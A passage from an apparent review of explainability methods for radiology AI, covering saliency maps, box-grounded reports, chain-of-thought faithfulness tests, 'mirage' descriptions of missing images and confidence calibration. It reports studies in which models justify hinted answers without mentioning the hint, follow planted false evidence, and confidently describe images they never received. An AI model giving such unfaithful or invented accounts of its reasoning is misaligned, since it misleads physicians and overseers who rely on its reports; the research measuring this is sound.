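Arun and colleagues also tested whether the maps highlighted the abnormality. Their pneumothorax test set had 1,068 films, 246 of them positive, with each pneumothorax outlined. They scored every map pixel by pixel, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when a map picks out the whole abnormality and nothing else. The best method, XRAI, scored 0.224. A U-Net, a network trained directly to draw the outlines, scored 0.404.

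As a cruder comparison, the researchers averaged the outlines from the training and validation films into one fixed mask and applied it to every patient. For pneumothorax, this mask did as well as or better than most of the saliency methods, scoring 0.142. A radiologist given such a map would learn little beyond where pneumothoraces usually occur. For pneumonia, the mask scored 0.465, and only XRAI beat it, with 0.519.

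XRAI located the abnormality better than the other methods on both sets of films, but it failed the random-weights test on both. Its maps often looked plausible but depended little on what the network had learned. Arun and colleagues recommend that developers who want to locate abnormalities train a model to do so, instead of extracting the location from a classifier afterwards.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) added a human comparison. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest films, and three others independently outlined the same findings. The researchers then measured how closely the second group's outlines and the maps from seven saliency methods each matched the first group's outlines.

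One of the paper's measures was overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two squares of 4 by 4 units, one shifted sideways by 2 units from the other, share 4 × 2 = 8 square units and together cover 16 + 16 − 8 = 24, so their overlap is 8/24, or 0.33. The other measure was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the hottest pixel of the map, or the point that a radiologist marked as most representative, lies inside the reference outline. The hit rate is more lenient about size. In one of the paper's examples, a map for fluid around the lung had an overlap of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

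Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods overall, but its hit rate averaged 29.4% below the radiologists'. Its overlap was about a quarter lower on average, although it beat the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation. It did worst on findings that were small, irregular or multiple. For lung lesions, the category that includes nodules, its hit rate was 65.9% lower than the radiologists'. The classifier recognised medical devices such as tubes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's hottest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues can't tell whether the saliency method or the classifier was at fault, because a badly placed map may accurately show that the classifier used the wrong part of the film.

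The 2026 study by Chapagai and colleagues used the same kind of outlines and found a similar gap. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a transformer, a newer type of network. The figure for radiologists was 88.8%. On films from the hospital that supplied the training data, the transformer's hottest point never fell on a pneumothorax.

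They also tested whether a strange-looking map is a sign of an error. They trained both classifiers on films from the US National Institutes of Health and applied them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, for 303,768 decisions per model. For each map they calculated how strongly the colour concentrated on the chest. This number would separate correct flags from false ones if misplaced colour went with wrong findings. For the convolutional network, this measure had an AUROC of 0.484 at the training hospital, which is no better than chance, and 0.618 in Hanoi. The distance between the classifier's score and its threshold did better at both, with AUROCs of 0.646 and 0.685.

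In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's flags were false. Keeping only the half of the flags with the highest scores cut this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps cut it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by the map was slightly worse than keeping every flag. Concentration on the chest is a crude criterion, though, because a map centred on the wrong lung would meet it, but a radiologist would notice the mistake at once. The study is strong evidence against using maps as an automatic alarm, but weaker evidence against having a radiologist look at them.

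The 2026 review is cautious about heat maps, which is consistent with these results. It cites a mammography study in which the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the lesion in only 41% of cases, and it advises radiologists to confirm a finding independently even when the heat map is in the right place. It also warns against choosing the map that matches one's own impression when two methods disagree. According to the review, maps can still help expose shortcuts, and its real examples include pneumothorax classifiers that respond to chest drains.

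### Why a heat map does not carry over to a sentence

Grad-CAM needs a number y to explain. A pneumothorax classifier outputs one, but a vision-language model produces a sentence one word (or part of a word) at a time, with a separate score for each. Selvaraju and colleagues note that y can be the score of a word in a caption, so Grad-CAM can produce separate maps for "small", "right-sided" and "pneumothorax" in the sentence "There is a small right-sided pneumothorax".

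These maps are hard to interpret as evidence for the sentence. Some are for words with no clinical meaning, such as "There". The score for each word depends on the preceding words as well as on the image. After "small right-sided", a model trained on chest reports has few likely continuations, so the image may have little influence on the word that names the disease.

A developer could target the whole sentence by adding the logarithms of the word scores. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the sentence's map, before negative values are removed, is the sum of the word maps. This mixes the contribution of "pneumothorax" with those of the grammatical words. Even if the map for "There is no consolidation" showed with perfect accuracy which pixels made the model write "no", it wouldn't be obvious which pixels a radiologist should expect to see highlighted.

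### Training a model to write sentences with boxes

A grounded report avoids the problem by including locations in the output. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid et al., 2024) defines it as a list of sentences that each describe at most one observation, with one or more boxes if the observation can be located on the image. Negative statements, normal anatomy and diffuse abnormalities need no box. According to the paper, Microsoft Research's chest X-ray model MAIRA-2 was the first to write a full findings section and locate each finding on the image.

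Such a model has to learn from reports whose sentences are already linked to boxes on the image, and these take a lot of work to make. *PadChest-GR* (de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) is a public set of 4,555 chest studies from a Spanish hospital. GPT-4 split each report into single findings and translated them into English. Two radiologists from a team of 14 then independently drew tight boxes around each positive finding, with the patient's earlier film, if there was one, beside the current one. They left a finding unboxed if the boxes would have covered more than half the image. Of 7,037 positive findings, 11.7% had no box.

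MAIRA-2's developers trained it on 510,848 examples, 14% of which were grounded reports, most of which came from private American data. They divided the image into a 100 by 100 grid and added a symbol to the model's vocabulary for each horizontal and each vertical position. After writing a sentence, the model can write four of these symbols to mark a box on the image, two for the top left corner and two for the bottom right. It learns to produce these symbols the same way it learns to produce words.

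In this format, the draft for the emergency patient might look like this. The coordinates are invented. The patient's right side is on the left of the image, as usual in radiology.

| Sentence | Box (left, top, right, bottom) | What the radiologist still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| There is a small right-sided pneumothorax. | 12, 8, 36, 22 | Look for the edge of the lung inside the box |
| There is no consolidation. | None | Search both lungs |
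| There is a 9 mm nodule. | 68, 40, 71, 43 | Rule out a nipple shadow and measure the nodule |
| The nodule is unchanged since the earlier film. | 68, 40, 71, 43 | Open the earlier film, find the nodule and compare |

The box helps most with the pneumothorax, because a radiologist can usually tell at a glance whether the lung edge is visible inside it.

The box around the nodule gives the location that the original sentence lacked, so the physician does not have to search for it. The box does not verify the nodule's size, because its width is always a whole number of grid steps. On a film 35 cm wide, one step is 3.5 mm, so a box three steps wide measures 10.5 mm and the next smaller one measures 7 mm.

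When the model reports no consolidation, there is nothing to draw a box around. A normal film and a film on which the model missed a pneumonia would both come without a box, so the radiologist still has to search the lungs.

Writing one observation per sentence pushes the model to state what has not changed, which the original draft left open. The radiologist still needs the old film to check the comparison, because a box on the new one doesn't show how the nodule looked before.

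### Scoring the text and the location

A grounded report can be wrong in its words, its boxes or both. Bannur and colleagues devised a set of measures called RadFact to separate these errors. A language model checks whether the radiologist's report supports each sentence of the draft, and the share of supported sentences is the logical precision. The model also checks whether the draft supports each of the radiologist's sentences. The share it supports is the logical recall, which falls when the draft leaves findings out.

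RadFact then counts a sentence's location as correct if at least half of the pixels in its boxes lie inside the radiologist's boxes for the matching findings. Grounding precision is the share of boxed sentences with correct text whose location is also correct. Spatial precision is the share of all boxed sentences with both correct text and a correct location.

On the PadChest-GR test set, 37.1% of the sentences that MAIRA-2 paired with a box had both correct text and a correctly placed box (spatial precision). Among boxed sentences with correct text, 80.2% had a correctly placed box (grounding precision). These figures imply that only about 46% of boxed sentences had correct text, so the radiologist's report did not support more than half of them. On a second, American test set, spatial precision was 33.5% and grounding precision 68.8%, which implies that about 49% of boxed sentences had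 correct text.

MAIRA-2 was therefore much better at locating real findings than at reporting only real ones. A radiologist who used its boxes would spend much of the time examining places where the reported abnormality was absent, or where the original radiologist had not thought it worth mentioning. These checks are a nuisance, but they are also how the boxes help a radiologist catch invented findings. On the American set, MAIRA-2's boxes covered the radiologists' boxes for over 90% of correctly described findings, which suggests that the misplaced boxes were often too large rather than in the wrong part of the chest.

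The half-of-the-pixels rule is more lenient on some errors than an overlap threshold. If a model draws a 4 by 4 box inside a radiologist's 8 by 8 box, RadFact's precision check accepts it because all of its pixels lie inside, but the overlap is only 16/64, or 0.25. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the usual convention in object detection and counts a box as correct only if the overlap exceeds 0.5, which would rule out this box and the two shifted squares.

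Radiologists would often fail that standard too. In PadChest-GR, where two readers drew boxes for 5,242 findings, the median overlap was 0.530, so not much more than half of the second readers' boxes would pass. Some readers drew many small boxes around patches of abnormal lung, and others drew one large box. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) points out a further weakness in the older, widely used ChestX-ray14 set, where a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes after seeing the name of the finding. A model's location score can't be much more precise than the reference boxes used to calculate it.

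### Newer models and CT

Other developers now use MAIRA-2 as a baseline. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) names CURE, a 2026 model by Messina and colleagues, as the state of the art in locating findings and writing grounded reports. More accurate boxes would not be enough if the text stayed weak. On one public set of chest films, *RadMatch* (2026) found that MAIRA-2's reports were barely better than a fixed "normal" report, and the difference could be due to chance.

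On CT, a location could save more work, because a radiologist has to look through hundreds of slices and a box could show which one to open. The location is also harder to get right, because the same shift reduces overlap more in three dimensions than in two. Two 4 by 4 squares shifted by 2 units in each direction share 4 of the 28 square units they cover together, an overlap of 0.14. Two 4 by 4 by 4 cubes shifted the same way share 8 of 120 cubic units, or 0.07.

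*RadSight* (2026) presents CT cases in which its model locates both whole organs and small lesions in three dimensions. It also presents chest films on which the model's boxes for pneumothorax and pneumonia overlap the reference better than those of earlier methods. These cases were selected, so a radiologist cannot use them to estimate how often the model errs. *Enhancing Fine-Grained Spatial Grounding in 3D CT Report Generation via Discriminative Guidance* (2026) reports how accurately a model called DCP-2 detects findings on chest CT, but not how accurately it locates them. On average across 16 findings, the model detected 81% of those present, and only 40% of its positive answers were correct. For nodules, 91% of positive answers were correct. At the average rate, a radiologist checking the model's boxes would see three false findings for every two real ones, even if the model placed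 the boxes for the real ones perfectly.

### The right place or the true cause

A box may have played no part in producing the sentence it accompanies. This is certain when a separate model adds the box afterwards. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) tests one such model, MedGrounder, which takes sentences another model has written and marks where they apply on the image. MAIRA-2 produces both the sentence and the box, but it writes the sentence first, so it can't base the wording on coordinates it hasn't yet generated. The sentence and the box may draw on the same internal representation of the image, but the format doesn't guarantee this.

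The model might write "small right-sided pneumothorax" because it detected the chest drain, yet put the box at the top of the right lung because most pneumothorax boxes in its training data were there. Arun and colleagues' fixed mask shows how well a finding can be located from its usual position alone. A box placed this way would give a false account of how the model reached its conclusion.

A radiologist who has to sign the report can reply that, for verifying one visible finding, it matters more that the box is in the right place than that it shows what prompted the model. If the edge of the collapsed lung is visible inside the box, the pneumothorax is real, whatever led the model to mention it. If there is no edge, the radiologist checks the rest of that lung and, finding nothing, deletes the sentence. A faithful heat map that highlighted the drain would be less useful, because it would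 discredit the model's reasons without helping the radiologist determine whether the patient has a pneumothorax.

Pointing to the evidence on the image helps only if the physician can then see it. This works for a radiologist checking for a pneumothorax, but not for a prediction that the heart is pumping weakly. It works only partly for a physician who lacks the skill to read the film, who could mistake a boxed skin fold for a pneumothorax because the box is where a pneumothorax would appear.

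For findings physicians can see, a box on the image meets the AMA's test of an explanation they can interpret and act on, but it does not show how the tool arrived at its output.

The true cause of a model's output matters more to a hospital that is choosing or monitoring the model. A model that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax will do well on patients who already have a drain but may miss the pneumothorax in a new patient who needs one. Correct boxes around the pneumothorax on treated patients' films would hide this fault. A heat map that highlighted the drain could reveal it, and the hospital could then test the model on films of untreated patients.

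## Written reasoning and whether it reflects how the model decided

A vision-language model can also give its grounds in words. Many models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. For the emergency patient's pneumothorax, an invented example might read:

> A thin pleural line runs along the top of the right lung, with no lung markings beyond it. The gap between the line and the ribs is narrow, so the pneumothorax is small.

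A model's written reasoning can read like a radiologist's dictation even if it doesn't reflect how the model decided. The model may have based its answer on a chest drain in the image and then written reasoning to fit. Physicians can't tell from the text alone whether this happened, so researchers change the text or the image and check whether the answer changes.

### How a model writes its reasoning

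A vision encoder converts the film into a list of vectors, and the language model receives these together with the question. It then writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written. For reasoning r followed by an answer a, the probability of the whole output is

> P(r, a | image, question) = P(r | image, question) × P(a | image, question, r)

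The last term shows how the reasoning can have no effect on the answer. When the model writes its answer, it has the image, the question and its own reasoning available, and it can rely on any of them. It may base the answer on the sentence about lung markings, on the drain in the image, or on the question alone, since people tend to ask about a pneumothorax when they have reason to suspect one. The reasoning could be identical in each case.

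Training can encourage a model to write convincing justifications that may not reflect how it reached a diagnosis. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), a medical model drafted each rationale in the training set from the image, its source text, the question and the correct answer, and was instructed to explain why that answer was correct. A model trained on such examples learns which observations usually go with which diagnosis, so it can cite those observations whether or not it used them to reach the diagnosis.

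Writing out the reasoning doesn't reliably improve the answer either. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that both general-purpose and medical models often did worse on questions about medical images when they used chain of thought than when they answered directly. They attribute this to weak perception, with models unsure of subtle signs and later steps compounding the early uncertainty. For example, a model that mistakes a skin fold for the edge of the lung in its first sentence may base the rest of its reasoning on that mistake.

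### Changing the reasoning or adding a hint

The tests come from work on text-only models. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted hints in the prompt, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the correct option was always "A". The models chose the hinted answer more often and justified it without mentioning the pattern. The same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the model's reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it.

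A researcher could try all of these on the pneumothorax example. To shorten the reasoning, the researcher would delete the last two sentences and ask for the answer. If the answer stays the same no matter how much text the researcher deletes, the deleted text probably contributed little. To insert an error, the researcher would change the second sentence to "Lung markings continue beyond it", which suggests a skin fold. A model that relies on its reasoning should now answer "no".

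A paraphrase changes the wording but not the facts, so the answer should stay the same. The share of answers that change anyway gives a baseline for the other tests. To test the effect of a biasing hint, the researcher would add that a colleague saw no pneumothorax, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the colleague.

In 2025, Moll and colleagues tested how models responded to hints added to chest X-ray questions, using a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box on the image. According to the summary in *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026), hints in the text shifted the explanations more than hints in the image did, and accuracy did not go together with the quality of the explanation. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites similar work outside medicine, in which models rarely mentioned biases that came from the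 image. Many of the likely shortcuts in radiology, such as a chest drain, are in the image, so models may be least likely to mention them in their reasoning.

### Does the answer follow an edited finding?

Bhowal and colleagues applied the inserted-error test to medical images. They tested two fairly small open models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on VQA-RAD, a set of questions that clinicians wrote about roughly 315 radiology images. Each model answered 1,000 questions with reasoning. The main results cover the closed, mostly yes-or-no questions, 515 for LLaVA-Med and 521 for MedGemma.

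Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then changed one clinical detail in each piece of reasoning, such as the side, the size or whether a finding was present. It also generated the answer that the edited text implied. The researchers kept the cases in which this answer differed from the tested model's own, gave the tested model the edited text, and counted how often it switched to the implied answer.

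The model might switch its answer because it derives the answer from its reasoning, or because it defers to any text it is given. To tell these apart, Bhowal and colleagues delivered the same edit in two ways. In one, they put the text in the prompt, labeled it "Evidence" and told the model to rely on it. In the other, they inserted the text in place of the model's own reasoning, and the model wrote only the answer. The second method requires control over the model's output, so they could use it only on open models.

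| Answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edit presented as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Edit inserted as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Inserted edits of presence or absence only | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Inserted edits of side only | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Paraphrases changed at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the clinical content. MedGemma's answers changed partly because the prompt instructed it to trust the evidence. When the researchers removed that instruction, the share of its answers that changed fell from 55.9% to 46.9%. Removing it made no significant difference for LLaVA-Med.

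The researchers also kept the text identical and varied only its stated source. MedGemma changed 46.1% of its answers when the text was labelled as a senior radiologist's note and 42.5% when it was labelled as a medical student's. LLaVA-Med responded similarly to those two labels, but it changed far fewer answers when the label was "your own earlier finding" (18.4%) than when it was "Evidence" (38.0%). Telling a model that it wrote a text evidently has a different effect from placing that text in its reasoning.

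These results suggest that the written reasoning affects the answer. When edited reasoning was put in place of the model's own text, the answer followed the edit in most cases. But LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 10.7 words, as in "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". That sentence is almost the same as the answer to a question about an enlarged heart, so a model that changes its answer when the sentence is edited may only be staying consistent with the previous line.

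The test also counts a model as unfaithful if it rechecks the film and rejects the planted error, which is what a physician would want it to do. The models did this too rarely, and the false evidence cut MedGemma's accuracy from 71.8% to 47.6% and LLaVA-Med's from 57.9% to 52.0%. A mistaken earlier report could mislead a model that drafts reports in the same way.

The figures for left-right errors come from only 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, but such an error could put a drain in the wrong side of the chest. Even if the reasoning names the right lung, the conclusion may name the left, so a radiologist has to check the side stated in the conclusion.

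Editing a model's written reasoning tests whether the text leads to the answer, but not whether the text came from the image. A model might write "enlarged" only because the question asked about enlargement. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced the image with a grey rectangle, editing the evidence changed 38.7% of LLaVA-Med's answers, compared with 36.3% with the original image, and 68.3% of MedGemma's, compared with 55.9%.

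### Describing scans that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, in medicine and other fields, and sent them without any pictures to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. Most models did so 90% to 100% of the time when the prompt included the extra instructions that benchmark tests often add. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage.

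The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a nonexistent chest X-ray, brain MRI, electrocardiogram, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. "Normal" and refusals were among the most frequent replies, but diagnoses of disease outnumbered the two combined, and heart attack and melanoma were common. If an image failed to upload, a model that tends to invent disease could return an urgent finding instead of an error.

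Four leading models also kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks, three of them medical, when the images were removed. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions from ReXVQA, a large public benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

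A fluent description of a film is therefore not evidence that the model has seen one. The benchmark scores are harder to interpret because they reflect clues in the questions as well as the models' habits. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models could answer without its image, which cut one medical benchmark from 2,000 questions to 514. GPT-5.1's accuracy on it fell from 65.5% to 41.1%, though the filter presumably removed easy questions along with those that gave away their answers. They do not claim that models never use images.

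It is harder to establish whether a model used an image that it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that this cannot be determined from the output alone, and compares responses with and without the image. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made a similar comparison using 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B each question with the correct image, with a blank one, and with an unrelated one from the same benchmark. They did the same with two versions of the model further trained on medical questions, one on text alone and one on text with images.

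The three models made specific claims about the image in 68% to 74% of their responses. In more than half of those responses, the model gave the same answer when shown the unrelated image. One question was whether the liver was normal on an abdominal CT. When the researchers substituted a chest X-ray, the text-trained model wrote that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, but then wrote that the liver looked normal in size and shape. The image-trained model wrote that it could not tell from a chest X-ray.

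A model can use the image and still give the same answer when shown the wrong one. If half the images in a set call for "yes" and half for "no", a perfect reader would give the same answer to two randomly chosen images half the time. Comparing models gives better evidence. Training on images with a reward only for correct answers raised accuracy slightly, from 56.5% to 58.8%, which could be due to chance, but the share of answers that stayed the same with the wrong image rose from 51.8% to 60.2%.

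### Removing only the finding

Swapping the image changes everything in it at once. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, instead erased only the abnormality and filled the gap with artificial tissue. The control was to erase a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image. A model that relies on the abnormality should change its answer when the abnormality is erased, but not when the control patch is.

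One researcher tested nine current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 219 images with abnormalities from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, CT and MRI. The models answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the images with the abnormality intact. After he erased the abnormality, they still reported it in 41% to 62% of cases.

The second range may overstate how often models report findings that are not in the image. Two trainee physicians read a sample of the images without knowing which had been edited, and they said the finding was present in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Outside colonoscopy, the editing may have left signs of disease, so a model that reported them was not necessarily wrong. In colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings indicated that the erasures had worked, the leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. The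 evidence that current models report absent findings is therefore good for polyps but weaker for chest films.

*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to single phrases. For "right-sided pneumothorax", a separate model would mark the region that the phrase seems to refer to. The program would disrupt that part of the film, ask the original model for its text again, and compare the two versions. If the phrase still appeared, it probably didn't depend on that region. For "no consolidation" there may be no region to mark, so the program treats the whole film as the region. A phrase that disappears could still be false, because a model that mistook a skin fold for the lung edge would also change its text once the fold was gone.

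### Training models to depend on the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. If A is the answer, Q the question and V the image, a model that ignores the image can come within

> H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

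of the lowest possible average penalty. H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose the image always shows whether there is a pneumothorax. If the answer to half the training questions about pneumothorax is "yes", the image provides 1 bit of information per question. If the answer to 90% of them is "yes", it provides only 0.47 bits, so the model gains less by using the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn from them to decline to answer.

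Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline to answer when the image was blank or wrong for the question. They first trained the models to match questions with the right images. They then showed them each training question with its own image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of another kind. They did 15 training runs on ten models, with material that ranged from chest radiographs to documents. Before the training, the models answered as if the image were valid on 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images. Afterwards, they did so on 3% to 18%.

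The models no longer treated blank images as valid, and most of the remaining failures involved an incorrect image of the expected type, which in a hospital would be another patient's chest film. The models also began to decline some valid images, at rates from 3.5% to 25% over four runs of the same model. Even if a model declines incorrect images, its written reasoning may not reflect how it interpreted the correct one.

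Another approach is to reward a model for changing its answer when the image changes. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) trained a model called CORAL this way. They gave it one point for a correct answer and half a point for changing its answer, even to a wrong one, when they substituted a similar image with a different correct answer. Accuracy on 400 questions rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, although the training and test benchmarks overlapped. But CORAL gave the same answer to a scrambled image 69.8% of the time, up from 51.8% before this training, so by that measure it depended less on the image.

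It is also not entirely clear what that measure captures, because *Beyond Accuracy* and the CORAL paper report matching figures for the starting model but describe the substitute image differently. *Beyond Accuracy* describes it as a different image, while the CORAL paper describes it as the same image with its patches rearranged.

### Reasoning steps tied to boxes

For *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), three doctors wrote out the reasoning for about 12,000 slices from brain MRI scans. They drew boxes around the relevant areas, described what was there, graded it on standard scales, and classified the slice as showing no, mild or moderate dementia. The whole dataset took around 2,100 hours of expert work. A model trained on it writes the same four steps in the same order. Because the model produces the box first, its description can depend on the box, whereas in MAIRA-2's grounded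 reports the sentence comes before the box.

Training on the steps made the models more accurate. ExGra-Med, a medical model, got 49.4% of the categories right after training on the categories alone and 60.4% after training on all four steps. Reasoning written by GPT-4.1 helped less, by 4 to 5 percentage points across the medical models. ExGra-Med's boxes overlapped with the doctors' by an average of 25.3% after training on the doctors' annotations and 4.3% after training on GPT-4.1's. Even 25.3% is low enough that a radiologist would often find the box misplaced.

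Le-Duc and colleagues then tested whether each step influenced the next. Giving ExGra-Med the doctors' boxes raised its accuracy by only about 2 points, but adding the doctors' descriptions raised it to 99%. The category evidently depended on the description, which depended only weakly on the box. Drawing the boxes on the image gave an accuracy of 73%, compared with 62% for listing their coordinates. An extra training term that pulled the model's internal representation of the text towards the boxed area raised accuracy from the original 60.4% to 62.5%.

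A description such as "no atrophy" almost reveals the category, which makes the 99% less impressive. The slices came from only 64 patients, nine of whom supplied the test slices. The final answer is also a poor test of whether radiologists can verify a model's conclusions against the scan, because the severity of dementia depends on how a patient thinks and functions, which they cannot judge from one slice.

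*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that first learned from examples of reasoning and then received rewards for naming the correct set of abnormalities. Adding the rewards improved its results over training on the examples alone. Experts rated its reasoning as accurate, suitably qualified and useful. But the reward depended only on the list of abnormalities, so a model that named a pneumothorax because of a chest drain would receive the same reward as one that had found the edge of the lung. The experts' ratings show that the reasoning was plausible but don't establish whether it reflected how the model decided.

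### Is unfaithful reasoning still useful?

Asadi and colleagues conclude that reasoning alone cannot certify that a model used the image. On a stricter view, unfaithful reasoning is worthless or even harmful for oversight, because it reassures physicians without telling them how the model decided. The opposing view, which is also the reason for preferring well-placed boxes to faithful heat maps, is that a radiologist signing a draft needs to know about the patient, not the model. If the reasoning includes the claim that there are no lung markings beyond the line, the radiologist can check the image.

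The second view holds only for some kinds of statement. These are invented steps that a model might write for the four sentences of the draft:

| Sentence in the draft | A step the radiologist can check | A step the radiologist cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| There is a small right-sided pneumothorax. | "There are no lung markings beyond the line." | "I recognised the typical pattern." |
| There is no consolidation. | "The outline of the left diaphragm is sharp." | "I examined both lungs carefully." |
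| There is a 9 mm nodule. | "It lies above the level of the nipples." | "I considered a nipple shadow and rejected it." |
| Unchanged since the earlier film. | "The nodule measured 9 mm on the earlier film." | "I compared the two films." |

A radiologist can check the steps about the patient but should give no weight to the steps about what the model did, because models have described images they were never given. If the reasoning includes "I compared the two films", a record of the model's inputs could at least show whether it received both.

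A checkable step can be true and still mislead. A skin fold also produces a thin line near the edge of the chest, so a radiologist who confirmed only the line might accept a false diagnosis of pneumothorax. The sentence about lung markings is more useful because it would be false for most skin folds. A model that writes its reasoning to fit an answer may well choose observations that support the answer and leave out those that don't. The radiologist then has to think of the missing observation, which takes the same knowledge as reading the film unaided.

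Written reasoning helps physicians least when they are verifying negative findings. A sharp outline of the left diaphragm is good evidence against consolidation in the part of the lung that touches it, but it reveals little about the rest of either lung, which the radiologist still has to search.

The stricter view is therefore too strong for a finding that the radiologist can see. Even an unfaithful sentence can speed up a check or expose a mistake if it names a specific, decisive sign. If the model never received the film and invented a pneumothorax, a radiologist who looked for the described line would not find it. An emergency physician who cannot read the film could not catch the error this way. Experiments with readers can test how such text affects physicians' accuracy in practice.

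The stricter view is correct for a hospital choosing or monitoring a model, because written reasoning about pleural lines can hide a reliance on chest drains, just as correct boxes can. The hospital would learn more by giving the model a blank image or another patient's film and recording what it reports.

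## Uncertainty scores and automated checks of a draft report

Even with a box and a line of reasoning for every sentence, a radiologist does not know which sentences are most likely to be wrong. Software can score the sentences so the radiologist can check the doubtful ones first. The score can come from the model's stated confidence, from repeated drafts of the same report, or from a second program that tests each claim.

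### Stated confidence and calibration

Radiologists express doubt through their wording. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) counted hedging terms in 276,778 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public database of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, and found about one for every two reports. Almost half of these terms were "likely", "may" or "appears". A model trained on such reports learns where radiologists usually hedge. If it writes "likely pneumonia", it may only be repeating a customary phrase, and the wording does not show how often the model is wrong about pneumonia.

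A numerical confidence can be tested. A model is calibrated if 90% of the sentences that it rates at 90% are correct, and likewise at every other level. Suppose a model rates 60 sentences at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6. If 45 of the 60 are correct (0.75) and 22 of the 40 (0.55), the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of sentences:

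> ECE = (60/100) × 0.15 + (40/100) × 0.05 = 0.11

A low ECE is not enough for a radiologist to decide which sentences to check first. If 42% of a model's sentences are correct and it gives every sentence a score of 0.42, its ECE is zero, but the radiologist can't use identical scores to choose where to start. Correct sentences also have to score higher than incorrect ones, which AUROC measures.

Models tend to do badly on both counts when they simply state their confidence. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), language models checking reports for errors rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and mostly answered 5. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026), MedGemma rated its confidence in each sentence of its chest X-ray reports from 0 to 10. Radiologists' reports supported 44.7% of the sentences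 it rated 10, hardly more than the 42.5% for all sentences. The ECE was 0.438 and the AUROC was 0.558.

They then trained the model with a reward for honest ratings. For a stated confidence p, with f equal to 1 if the radiologist's report supports the sentence and 0 if it does not, the reward is proportional to

> f ln p + (1 − f) ln(1 − p)

If a type of sentence is right 60% of the time, a model that rates such sentences at 0.6 scores −0.67 on average, while one that rates them at 0.9 scores −0.98, because the formula heavily penalizes confident errors. Training lowered the ECE to 0.239 and raised the AUROC to 0.633. After training, the model gave a 10 to only 53 of 6,317 sentences, and the radiologists' reports supported 64.2% of those 53.

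In a version with one rating per report, three raters assessed 50 reports. The correlation between the model's confidence and their average rating rose from 0.07 to 0.27, which is still weak. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also advise against automatically deleting doubtful sentences. When they kept only the sentences rated 10, a score of overall report quality fell from 0.262 to 0.097, because this also removed correct content.

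Harrison.ai's model also gives a confidence score with its answers. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, the score stays between 0.80 and 0.82 during a sample conversation about an ankle fracture and falls to 0.76 for a correct answer about an 1895 X-ray of a hand. The vendor presents the narrow range as a sign of stability. But a radiologist could hardly rank sentences by such similar scores unless small differences reliably corresponded to errors, which a few examples cannot establish.

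### Writing the report ten times

Another approach is to run the model several times on the same film and see what changes. The program first raises the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. A language model then groups the versions of each claim by meaning, putting two statements together if each implies the other. "Small right pneumothorax" and "a little air in the right pleural space" would probably go into the same group. Finally, the program calculates the share p of drafts in each group and the semantic entropy:

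> H = −Σ p ln p

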